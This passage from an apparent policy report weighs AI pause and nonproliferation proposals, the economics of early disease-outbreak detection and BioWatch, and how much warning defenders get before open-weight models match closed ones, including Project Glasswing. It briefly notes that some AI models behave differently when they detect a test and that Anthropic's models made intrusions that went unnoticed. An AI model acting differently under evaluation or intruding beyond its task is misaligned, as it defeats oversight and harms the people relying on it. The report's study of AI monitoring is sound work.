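Many people in the AI industry believe that if superintelligence is possible, someone will eventually invent it. Martin, a former US Treasury official, says that an indefinite pause is impractical for anyone who accepts this, and that the aim of slowing down is to gain time for safeguards. He describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

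Scher and colleagues agree that a partial halt would fail. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They acknowledge that the political will for a global agreement doesn't exist, and suggest starting with measures that build trust between governments.

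Companies have recently shown some willingness to pause work voluntarily, but the delays are short and the companies can end them when they like. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

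Others object that a halt would do harm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and cites medical research and cyber defence among the benefits. OpenAI instead proposes that developers agree on limits that rise as safety methods improve, and prove they have enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that the company hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Platformer reports that some investors dismiss talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to write rules that protect them from competition.

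A halt would also give governments new powers to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a good answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is a long way off, the public would live under the surveillance and give up the benefits of better AI for much less protection.

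Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies the sacrifices required to limit AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such estimates and would not accept one as a basis for policy.

### Nonproliferation as a middle course

Hendrycks and colleagues also want limits, but they consider a voluntary moratorium hopeless. Armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing development in secret. This objection applies less to MIRI's plan because it includes inspections and penalties, but it is still unclear why the great powers would sign.

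Their own strategy lets states continue developing AI while keeping the most dangerous systems from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each buyer and would have to report every transfer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could estimate its location from signal delays and disable itself in the wrong country. Developers would guard their models' parameters against theft and train the models to refuse dangerous requests.

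Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers. A state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence could spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training, then openly attack the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They believe this threat already exists and could delay superintelligence without a treaty. The threat works only if spies detect the project in time and can distinguish it from an ordinary AI service. A mistake could start a war, so they recommend inspections, a shared understanding of how each side would escalate, and data centres far from cities.

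Controls on chips also become less effective as the computing needed for a given capability falls, which was Toner's main point in reply. Scher and colleagues would slow that fall by banning research. Hendrycks and colleagues would only try to keep the results of such research secret, so their controls are more likely to delay the spread of dangerous AI than to prevent it. Hospitals would have to use the delay to replace their software.

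## What earlier detection of outbreaks has been worth

Defenders will sometimes get a few days' or weeks' notice of a danger from AI, and someone has to decide how much to pay for that notice. The closest evidence of its value comes from public health research on infectious diseases. Researchers usually fit a computer model to a past outbreak, rerun it as if the outbreak had been detected earlier, and compare the deaths and costs.

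Even for diseases, there is little evidence of what earlier detection has been worth. Fan, Smitham and colleagues point out in *Strategic Investment in Surveillance for Pandemic Preparedness* that investments in surveillance are hard to assess before a pandemic arrives. According to the Brown University Pandemic Center, few researchers have rigorously analysed whether testing wastewater is cost-effective, and funding for the testing tends to surge in a crisis and fade afterwards.

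### A few days' warning in Ontario

People infected with COVID-19 shed the virus in their stool, often before they feel ill, so a laboratory can find it in sewage even if nobody gets tested. In 2023–24 the Canadian province of Ontario spent C$15 million sampling wastewater at 59 sites, three to five times a week.

Sahakyan, Champredon and colleagues (2026), in *Economic evaluation of wastewater surveillance in Ontario, Canada*, asked whether wastewater surveillance is worth keeping alongside ordinary surveillance based on clinical tests and hospital reports. They modelled ten years of sampling for Ontario's 14 million people, assuming one outbreak like the Omicron wave of COVID-19 and no benefit in the other nine years. They valued a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life in full health, at C$50,000, and added the savings on treatment. The table shows the most the province could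 spend each year, in millions of Canadian dollars, for the programme to remain worthwhile.

| Days gained | Outbreak in year 1 | Outbreak in year 10 | Outbreak in year 1, with lasting illness in 15% of those infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 22.1 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 104.7 |
| 10 | 116.6 | 102.0 | 194.3 |

One day's warning would prevent about 735 hospital admissions and 81 deaths, and ten days' warning would prevent about 6,300 admissions and 700 deaths. If lasting illness is left out, a programme costing C$15 million would fall just short of justifying its cost with one day's warning and would easily justify it with three. Interpolating between these results puts the break-even point at a little over one day.

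Sahakyan and colleagues assumed these lead times, so their result depends on whether wastewater provides them. The American evidence is mixed. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, cite a New Haven study in which wastewater trends ran one to four days ahead of hospital admissions. For a much larger system in Massachusetts, they calculate that wastewater ran about a day behind. A province that already monitors its hospitals closely might therefore gain less than the break-even time.

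The assumption about the response matters even more. In the Ontario model, the government reacts to the alarm with measures that cut transmission by 75% at no cost. Sahakyan and colleagues argue that leaving out the cost makes little difference, because the government would impose the same measures anyway, only later. But leaving it out also means that a false alarm costs nothing in their model.

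Sahakyan and colleagues also considered a milder, slower-spreading outbreak, like the wave caused by the later XBB variant. Ten days' warning then prevents only about 900 admissions and 79 deaths. With three days' warning, the programme is worthwhile only if such an outbreak occurs in at least six of the ten years. The province would have to cut transmission by 75% each time, and the researchers doubt that a government could sustain this. The case for the programme therefore depends mainly on rare, severe outbreaks.

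The model leaves out some of the programme's benefits. It ignores the working days that people lose when they are ill, and the same samples can also be tested for influenza and other viruses at little extra cost. But developing a test for a new virus takes time, so wastewater monitoring may be of little use in the first wave of a pandemic.

The value of C$50,000 per QALY is a convention, and the public may put the figure lower. *Willingness to pay for health gains* (Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from early 2018 that asked about 3,000 people in six European countries what they would pay in monthly taxes for an international system to warn of outbreaks. In the basic scenario, their answers came to €17,400 per QALY. With three days' warning, Ontario's programme would cost between C$9,250 and C$12,926 per QALY, which is also below this figure. But the survey is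 a weak guide to budgets. People offered more money for a larger reduction in risk, but not proportionally more, so the value per QALY depends on the size of the reduction they were asked about.

### A higher estimate for a new pandemic

A RAND team reached a much larger figure for the first year of a pandemic like COVID-19. In *The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response*, Nascimento de Lima, Karr and colleagues modelled wastewater and air sampling that gives five days' more warning than watching for clusters of symptoms. In their model, the earlier warning reduces deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people, and the net benefit is $1,450 a person, with a range from $609 to $2,740.

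In the Ontario model, five days' warning of an outbreak in the first year is worth only about C$42 a person. Part of the gap arises because Omicron reached a population that already had some immunity. Even ten days' warning prevented only five deaths per 100,000, a third as many as five days' warning prevents in the RAND model. The rest comes largely from how the two teams value health. The RAND figure works out at nearly $10 million for each death avoided. The Ontario model values a year of life at C$50,000, and the typical person who died was 84, so each death avoided is worth far less.

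The difference affects how rare pandemics can be before permanent surveillance stops being worthwhile. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues conclude that it would be worthwhile even if a virus like the one that caused COVID-19 emerged once a century or less often. Ignoring discounting, a benefit of $1,450 a person spread over a hundred years is $14.50 a year, and Ontario's programme costs about C$1 a person. But by the Ontario estimate, five days' warning once a century is worth only 42 cents a year. Two finance ministries that agreed on how well the sensors work would therefore make opposite funding decisions if they accepted different estimates.

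The two teams agree that the value of earlier detection depends on the response. Nascimento de Lima and colleagues write that it "hinges on the effectiveness of public health interventions."

### Counting the cost of the response

In poorer countries, few people with COVID-19 ever took a test, so wastewater surveillance could give a longer lead over clinical testing. Mvundura, Ngwira and colleagues modelled its use in Blantyre, Malawi, and Kathmandu, Nepal, in *Cost-effectiveness of wastewater-based environmental surveillance for SARS-CoV-2* (2025). Unlike the Ontario team, they included the response's costs to the rest of society.

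In simulations by Mvundura and colleagues, a new variant arrives and spreads for up to six months. Clinics diagnose only 0.3% of infections, and the government acts when 30 people test positive on a single day. With wastewater surveillance, laboratories also test nine samples every three days, and the government acts on a single positive. When it acts, it encourages masks and social distancing, which cut transmission by 20%. The researchers ran each set of assumptions 1,000 times because chance has a large effect on how an outbreak develops.

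Testing wastewater starts the response a median of 20 days earlier in Blantyre and 10 days earlier in Kathmandu. Kathmandu gains less because it has more people, so its clinics reach 30 positive tests sooner. The table gives the results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

| | Blantyre | Kathmandu |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wastewater surveillance | $128,622 | $194,860 |
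| DALYs averted | 594 | 279 |
| Cost per DALY averted, health system only | $12 | saves money |
| Cost per DALY averted, including lost output | $1,005 | $11,717 |
| Most the country would pay per DALY | $61 | $249 |

The surveillance is good value for the health system in both cities but poor value for society as a whole, and almost all of the extra cost comes from the response. Masks and distancing slow the whole economy, and Mvundura and colleagues assumed that the percentage of output lost is about as large as the percentage cut in transmission. They call this conservative, since the real loss is almost certainly smaller. Surveillance would be worth its cost to society if the loss were less than a tenth of what they assumed, so that a 10% cut in transmission cost less than 1% of output. A mask rule might keep the loss that low, but closing workplaces probably wouldn't.

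The model also keeps the measures in place until the six months are over, so an alarm that comes 20 days earlier adds 20 days of lost output. Sahakyan and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that the warning makes the response start earlier without adding to its cost. Real governments are probably somewhere in between. If early action ended an outbreak sooner and officials then lifted the measures, a warning could even save output. Mvundura and colleagues accept that lifting the measures would be more realistic, but they had no data on when officials would do it.

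The strength of the response mattered far more than the details of the detection system. Sampling more often or at more sites made little difference. In Blantyre, surveillance averted 112 DALYs when the response cut transmission by 10% and 1,203 when it cut transmission by 30%, because weak measures mostly delay infections while strong ones can break whole chains of transmission. Surveillance was worth more when clinics diagnosed fewer than 1% of infections, because the government would otherwise have learned of the outbreak very late.

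A narrower response can cost much less. AlphaGalileo's *Economic Evaluation of Wastewater Surveillance for COVID-19 Testing in Long-Term Care Settings* describes a Japanese proposal that requires no changes from anyone outside care homes. A city recommends weekly tests in the homes once new cases pass 90 per million residents a day. In simulations, the net benefit was about $5,000 to $49,000 for a home with 100 residents and 60 staff.

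Sahakyan and colleagues cite another Japanese study, of a 100-person residential facility, in which wastewater testing was worthwhile when infections were moderately common but not when they were rare or very common. This fits the rule that information is worth most when it is unclear which choice is better. If almost nobody is infected, there is little reason to test the residents, and if many are, the facility should test everyone without waiting for the wastewater results.

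### Growth during the delay

Liu and colleagues examined how large an outbreak is when someone detects it. Their model starts with one infected person, who infects a random number of others, who infect more in turn. A detection system picks up each infected person with a certain probability. It raises the alarm after a set number of detections and a further delay. They also derived a formula that approximates the average result:

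Cases at detection ≈ *d* × *R*₀ᵍ / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that the system detects an infected person, and *d* is the number of detections needed for an alarm. *R*₀ is the number of people each case infects when nobody is taking precautions. The exponent *g* is the delay, in generations of infection, between the infection of the person who triggers the alarm and the alarm.

Suppose a hospital system detects 5% of infected people and needs five detections to identify an outbreak. On average, it takes 5 / 0.05 = 100 infections to produce them. But it takes time for the fifth patient to become ill enough for hospital and for the laboratory to run the test. If this takes two generations and each case infects 2.5 others, the outbreak grows by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, to 625 cases. With one more generation of delay, it reaches about 1,560.

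To make up for that extra generation, the system would have to detect 12.5% of infected people instead of 5%, or raise the alarm after two detections instead of five. A lower threshold would bring more false alarms. Faster laboratory work saves time without adding false alarms, and SecureBio hopes to get its results eleven days sooner. If a generation lasts a week and each case infects 2.5 others, an outbreak would then be about a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached when the result arrived.

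Liu and colleagues used their model to test whether better surveillance could have found COVID-19 earlier in Wuhan. They estimate that about 3,413 people had caught the virus by 29 December 2019, when health authorities received the first report of a cluster of pneumonia cases. If hospitals had routinely tested emergency patients with severe infections for families of dangerous viruses, they would have found the virus after about 2,292 cases. That is a third fewer cases, but only about three days (0.4 weeks) earlier, because the virus was spreading so fast.

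Wastewater monitoring would have detected the outbreak later than it was actually discovered, after about 4,575 cases. Sewage tests depend on the share of people who are infected, so the more people a plant serves, the more cases it takes to detect the virus. Liu and colleagues assumed that each plant served 650,000 people. With fewer than 480,000 people per plant, wastewater monitoring would have detected the outbreak earlier than it was discovered, and the median plant worldwide serves only 30,000. Testing air passengers with symptoms would not have helped, because too few people were both ill and travelling.

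These estimates are imprecise. When Liu and colleagues checked the model against the first COVID-19 cases in the 50 US states, its predictions were off by almost a week on average, which is more than the gain it shows for Wuhan. Hospital monitoring may therefore have saved a week or no time at all. Either way, the gain would have been small compared with the three and a half weeks between the first report and the city's lockdown.

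Liu and colleagues conclude that early detection would not have changed the course of COVID-19, yet three days' warning is enough to justify the programme in Ontario. Both can be true because three days' warning can prevent a couple of hundred deaths in a province, which is worth C$15 million a year, without stopping a pandemic.

### Diseases that spread unnoticed

Liu and colleagues calculate that hospital monitoring could have found HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, 110 weeks earlier than doctors would have found it without such monitoring. They modeled detection by doctors because there are few records of how many people had a disease when doctors first identified it. In the model, ordinary medical care is 0.67 times as likely as hospital monitoring to pick up each case. They chose this ratio to match what happened with COVID-19 and applied it to every disease.

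According to the formula, hospital monitoring will therefore always find an outbreak when it has about a third fewer cases. That means three days earlier for COVID-19 and two years earlier for HIV, which spreads slowly. So the 110 weeks reflect HIV's slow spread and are not evidence that monitoring is unusually good at finding it. Much more can be done with the same proportional head start against a slow disease. In two years researchers could develop a test and officials could begin to screen donated blood, while in three days a government can use only the measures it already has.

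Testing wastewater has an advantage when most infected people never feel ill. In the model, it detects polio when the outbreak is up to 52% smaller than it would be at detection without wastewater testing, because few people with polio go to hospital but many shed the virus.

Some people who work on pandemic preparedness conclude that early detection is poor value except against pathogens that spread unnoticed. A fast and severe disease soon fills hospitals, so doctors will find it anyway. Suppose sensors pick up a virus as contagious as measles on day 10 and officials need a week to confirm the result. If hospitals would have raised the alarm on day 15, the sensors have saved no time. Reliably finding such a virus much sooner might require testing a large share of the population every day, at a cost of billions.

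RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this view. It uses modelling to compare three ways to find a new pathogen in a deployed military population. The first relies on doctors to report unusual symptoms, and the second uses wearable devices to pick up bodily signs of infection. The third samples the environment continuously, and more intensively when outside reports suggest an outbreak. In all three, laboratories then sequence whatever genetic material is in the samples, so they don't need to know in advance which pathogen to look for.

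Environmental sampling was the fastest way to detect a virus like the original COVID-19 strain, followed by wearables. Both lost much of their advantage when the disease spread very easily, when most infected people had symptoms, or when people became infectious soon after catching it. Environmental sampling does better here than wastewater did in the Wuhan estimate, perhaps because a military deployment has far fewer people than a large city's sewage system serves. Demarsh and colleagues recommend a small trial to measure the real costs and performance.

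Nascimento de Lima and colleagues found that warning is worth more for more transmissible pathogens, because each day matters more when cases multiply quickly. However, they held the lead time at five days, and the sceptics are right that sensors gain fewer days against a fast disease. Whether those days are worth buying depends on how quickly people can use them. Two days' notice can help a hospital that already has masks in its storeroom, but it is too short for one that has to order them.

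SecureBio's wastewater project, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, mainly looks for pathogens that could infect many people before existing surveillance detected them, for instance because symptoms take a very long time to appear. Without deliberate monitoring, people might not discover such a pathogen until it had reached much of the world. In that case, almost all of the lead time would come from the monitoring. But nobody knows how likely such a pathogen is.

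### BioWatch

BioWatch, a US programme for detecting biological attacks, shows how hard it is to judge a warning system for an event that almost never happens. The Department of Homeland Security started it after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Machines in cities around the country draw air through filters, which technicians collect and take to public health laboratories. The programme had cost about $1 billion by 2012 (Los Angeles Times, 2012), and it cost another $87 million in the year before November 2015 (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds*, 2015).

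Nobody can say whether BioWatch would save any lives. To justify its cost of $87 million a year, it would need to save nine lives a year on average, at the value of nearly $10 million per death avoided used in the RAND pandemic model. That is equivalent to saving 900 lives in an attack that happens once a century, which seems a small number for a weapon that could kill thousands.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence on BioWatch in *Biosurveillance* (2015). Department of Homeland Security officials said the system could detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But the department had never specified how sensitive the system had to be to do this, so it couldn't interpret its own test results. It also couldn't release anthrax in a city, so it tested the equipment in sealed chambers and with harmless substitutes,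 and those results may not apply to a real street.

BioWatch is also slow, taking up to 36 hours to detect a pathogen. The department planned new machines that would analyse the air automatically in less than six hours, at an estimated cost of $3.1 billion over the first five years. Prototypes performed badly and the department cancelled the purchase in April 2014. GAO added that even a faster system would have uncertain benefits, because the number of lives saved depends on how quickly others respond.

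From 2003 to 2014 BioWatch produced 149 mistaken detections, or about one a month. The Department of Homeland Security objected to the term "false positive" because the machines had found something real. In some cases they had apparently detected close relatives of the tularemia germ that are harmless to people. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention still counted all 149 as false positives, which is the right count for a mayor deciding whether to hand out antibiotics.

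So many false alarms make a real one hard to believe. Suppose a monitored city suffers an attack once every 50 years and BioWatch catches 80% of them. At the average false alarm rate for those twelve years, fewer than one alarm in 700 would be real. Officials would be right to ask for confirmation before acting, which would use up some of the time the system is supposed to save. False alarms did become less frequent after 2013.

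The department then began work on a replacement, BD21. GAO's *Biodefense* warned in 2021 that pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can give off signals in the same range as a biological weapon. The department hoped software would learn to tell these substances from a weapon, but nobody had developed such software for use in a civilian city.

Before the 2026 World Cup, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense urged Congress to force the replacement of BioWatch. The commission thought patients arriving at hospitals would probably reveal an attack before BioWatch did, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*. If the commission is right, BioWatch provides no lead time and saves no lives, however likely an attack may be. HSToday reports that the commission also thought BD21 had failed to deliver better technology.

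### How far the results apply to AI

The lesson about delay applies most directly to AI. If AI-assisted attacks on hospitals doubled every week, a reporting deadline of 15 days, as in California's law, would let them more than quadruple before anyone had to report the first to the authorities. Under the 24-hour deadline in Britain's proposed bill, they would grow by about 10%.

The formula also suggests where a monitoring agency could improve. For AI, *p* is the chance that a hospital reports an attack and recognises AI's part in it, *d* is the number of reports analysts need before they see a pattern, and *g* is the time they take to see it and tell other hospitals. Since hospitals can seldom tell whether an attacker used AI, *p* is probably low. An agency that can't raise *p* could still sound the alarm after fewer reports, or read the reports faster.

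But the formula assumes that each case leads to more cases at a steady rate. A computer worm may spread this way, and so may a criminal technique that gangs copy from one another. When an open-weight model is released, however, thousands of people can get the same capability on the same day. An alarm after the first attack may then be too late for most victims, and only a test before release would give them much time.

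As with outbreaks, the value of early warning of AI failures also depends on the response, including the harm it does to people who were never at risk. If an alarm leads every hospital in a country to shut off remote access for a month, patients will miss appointments and doctors will lose access to records. As in Blantyre, a monitoring agency's own budget could be a small part of the total cost once the response to its alarms is included. A narrower response, such as disconnecting only the type of software under attack, might make the same alarm worth having.

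Monitoring is likely to gain much more time against hidden AI harms than against ransomware, just as it does for a disease without symptoms. Criminals who lock a hospital's records demand a ransom, so the hospital learns of the attack without a monitoring system. But an AI agent that copies patient records could go unnoticed for months, just as Anthropic overlooked its own models' intrusions until it went back through its tests.

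Other parts of the outbreak studies have no counterpart for AI. Sahakyan and colleagues could assume one severe outbreak in ten years, and then test one in twenty, because earlier epidemics make both plausible. Catastrophic AI misuse has no such record. It also lacks an agreed unit of measurement. Infections can be counted the same way in different places, but an "AI incident" can be one wrong answer or the failure of a national power grid. Without an agreed unit, nobody can estimate a growth rate or say how many cases a warning prevented.

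Criminals can also learn what an AI company monitors and switch to another model, and some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. A hit rate measured this year may therefore overstate next year's. Viruses evolve too, but not in response to which treatment plants a health department samples.

AI monitoring is more like BioWatch than like wastewater testing for COVID-19, because it is meant to catch rare events that someone may be trying to hide, and because a tester can find a real ability that turns out to be harmless in practice. GAO advised the Department of Homeland Security to decide what size of attack BioWatch must detect, and with what probability, before paying for upgrades. A government could require the same of an AI testing institute. The institute would have an advantage over BioWatch, because it could hide a harmless stand-in for a dangerous capability in a model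 and count how often its testers found it.

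## Whether warnings about AI come early enough

A warning about a dangerous AI capability comes early enough if defenders can finish their work before attackers can use that capability without restriction. This depends on how long the capability stays restricted after someone detects it and how long the defence takes to build. Researchers measured the restricted period several times in 2026. Building the defence can take from a few weeks for a software update to many years for a country's public computer systems.

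### How long a capability stays restricted

Developers can restrict the use of a capability only until an open-weight model has it too. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore the closest proxy for the adaptation buffer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. No open-weight model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177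 days behind.

A hospital should care more about the 64-day lag, which is how long it had to prepare for a freely available model of this ability, than about the 93-day one. The 93-day figure is how far open-weight models trail on a particular day, and it rises by one every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The lag at release also varies a lot. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so a hospital that planned around the average would sometimes have less time than it expected.

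The gap is wider for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

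Most of the difference between three months and six or seven seems to come from the skill being measured. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in May that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on Epoch AI's general index. The dates matter too, since Lee and Barry published their result before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for public questions.

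Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as a model Anthropic released in June. This suggests that the gap has broadly held.

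A model that lags behind the strongest ones can still do harm. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, to be well short of the strongest American closed models, but a criminal needs only a model that can break into the computers of a hospital that runs old software.

A developer can lengthen the gap by delaying the release of a model's weights. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. People without access to large computers may have to wait longer still. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home graphics card match the leading models within a year, although a criminal can also rent bigger machines. Someone could also end the gap immediately by stealing a closed model's weights.

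### What faster progress does to the gap

Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

If the makers of open-weight models also speed up and stay the same distance behind in ability, the gap in time shrinks in proportion. Edwards and Emberson's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index, which developers would cover in two months at twice the pace. For hacking, the gap of six to seven months would shrink to a little over three.

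The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure may be the better guide here because the gap depends on all the leading developers. It would shorten a gap of 6.5 months to 4.6 months. The gap would be 5.9 months at 1.1 times the old pace and 2.2 months at 2.9 times.

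If only the leaders speed up, the gap gets longer, because open-weight models need more time to reach each new level. Results so far fall between these cases. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap was about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, while AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking narrowed and then held steady. Open-weight models have apparently sped up too, but not enough to halve the gap. A hospital has roughly as many months as before to prepare for each advance, but the advances are larger.

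Testing uses up some of that time. METR spent 11 weeks (77 days) on its assessment of Anthropic. If a study of a new hacking capability took as long and began on the day of the model's release, an open-weight model that trailed by 64 days, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, would come out before the study was finished. Testing before release avoids this if the developer tells defenders the results.

### How long defences take

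People who discover a software flaw customarily keep the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn of it. This custom, which Anthropic follows, indicates how long the software industry expects a repair to take.

Many organisations install fixes quickly, but a large minority don't. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, during the year, organisations fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in the equipment that connects their networks to the internet, such as a hospital's remote login system. The median repair took 32 days.

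Vaccines take longer. Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The G7 countries have since backed a target of 100 days for a future pandemic. Neither figure includes the months needed to make enough doses and give them to people.

Upgrading public infrastructure takes years. In January 2022 the British government set out to make its most important functions much harder to attack by 2025 and every public body resilient to known methods of cyberattack by 2030. The National Audit Office concluded in *Government cyber resilience* (2025) that the government would miss the 2025 goal. Departments were still running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable those systems were.

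| What is timed | How long | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Time before open-weight models catch up** | | |
| General ability, latest model at release | 64 days | Raschka |
| General ability, lag on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Lee and Barry |
| **Time to build a defence** | | |
| Fixing a flaw in internet-facing equipment | median 32 days, for the 54% fixed | Verizon |
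| Keeping a new flaw private while others repair it | up to 90 days | Anthropic |
| Developing a COVID-19 vaccine | 326 days | public record |
| Making Britain's public bodies resilient to known attacks | 8 years planned | National Audit Office |

Only the software repairs can be finished within the gap of six and a half months. A hospital that hears of a specific flaw can usually install the fix within six months, and probably within 64 days. Britain's eight-year programme is about fifteen times as long as the gap, so nobody could have waited for a particular model before starting it. Better testing might add a few months' notice, which would help a great deal with an update but hardly at all with a national programme.

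For vaccines, the comparison is worse than the table suggests, because development can't start when the warning comes. A test may show that a model can help someone design a pathogen, but scientists can't develop a vaccine until they know which pathogen. The 326 days would therefore begin after the attack, however early the warning came. Between the warning and the attack, a government could prepare factories, stockpile masks or improve the screening of DNA orders.

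### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the largest attempt so far to use a period of restricted access for defence. It gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, early access to the Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

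Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their first month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in June. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic was giving more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

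In AISI's latest test, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the June model. If that model is at least as good at hacking as the April preview, defenders' head start lasted at most seven months, from 7 April until Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Their advantage over attackers using other closed models may have been small from the start. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier disputes that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's index somewhat supports him, with scores of 165 for Mythos Preview and 162 for GPT-5.5, which came out the same month.

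Outsiders can follow the repairs only for open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it reports to those projects. By 22 May, the company had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes, according to the dashboard as quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The share fixed was somewhat higher for flaws of high or critical severity, at 75 of 530 (14%), according to longform.social's account of Anthropic's May update.

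The number of recorded fixes rose to 202 by early September, then barely grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November the record contained 37,966 findings, of which projects had fixed 217. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. At that rate, another seven months of restricted access would add only about 50 recorded fixes.

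In September, VulnCheck found that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a project's maintainers, the volunteers who look after its code. About 8% of those were fixed. More than 99% of the findings were therefore unfixed, but the volunteers had not received most of them. There were too few people both to check findings before reporting them and to write the repairs. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

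The count also leaves out flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of VulnCheck's criticism, notes that these flaws never appear in the public record. Fixing them may be the most useful part of the work. Hospitals run a lot of this software, so Glasswing may have helped them much more than 217 repairs suggest. Outsiders can't check this, however, and Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to take its results on trust.

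In the autumn of 2026, open-source defenders already had far more findings than they could handle. The figures suggest that funding more detection then would have achieved little, while paying people to check findings and write repairs could have achieved a lot. Earlier notice helps if defenders can use the extra time to do more work.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw and then attack users who haven't updated. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 can do this. For six releases of the Firefox browser, the model turned fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users into working attacks that need one click from the victim. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The 45 days that industry custom allows after a fix are a risk if attackers can read the fix on the first day. Automatic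 updates shorten that period for a browser, but a hospital can't always restart a scanner or an infusion pump when an update arrives.

### How accurate the warnings are

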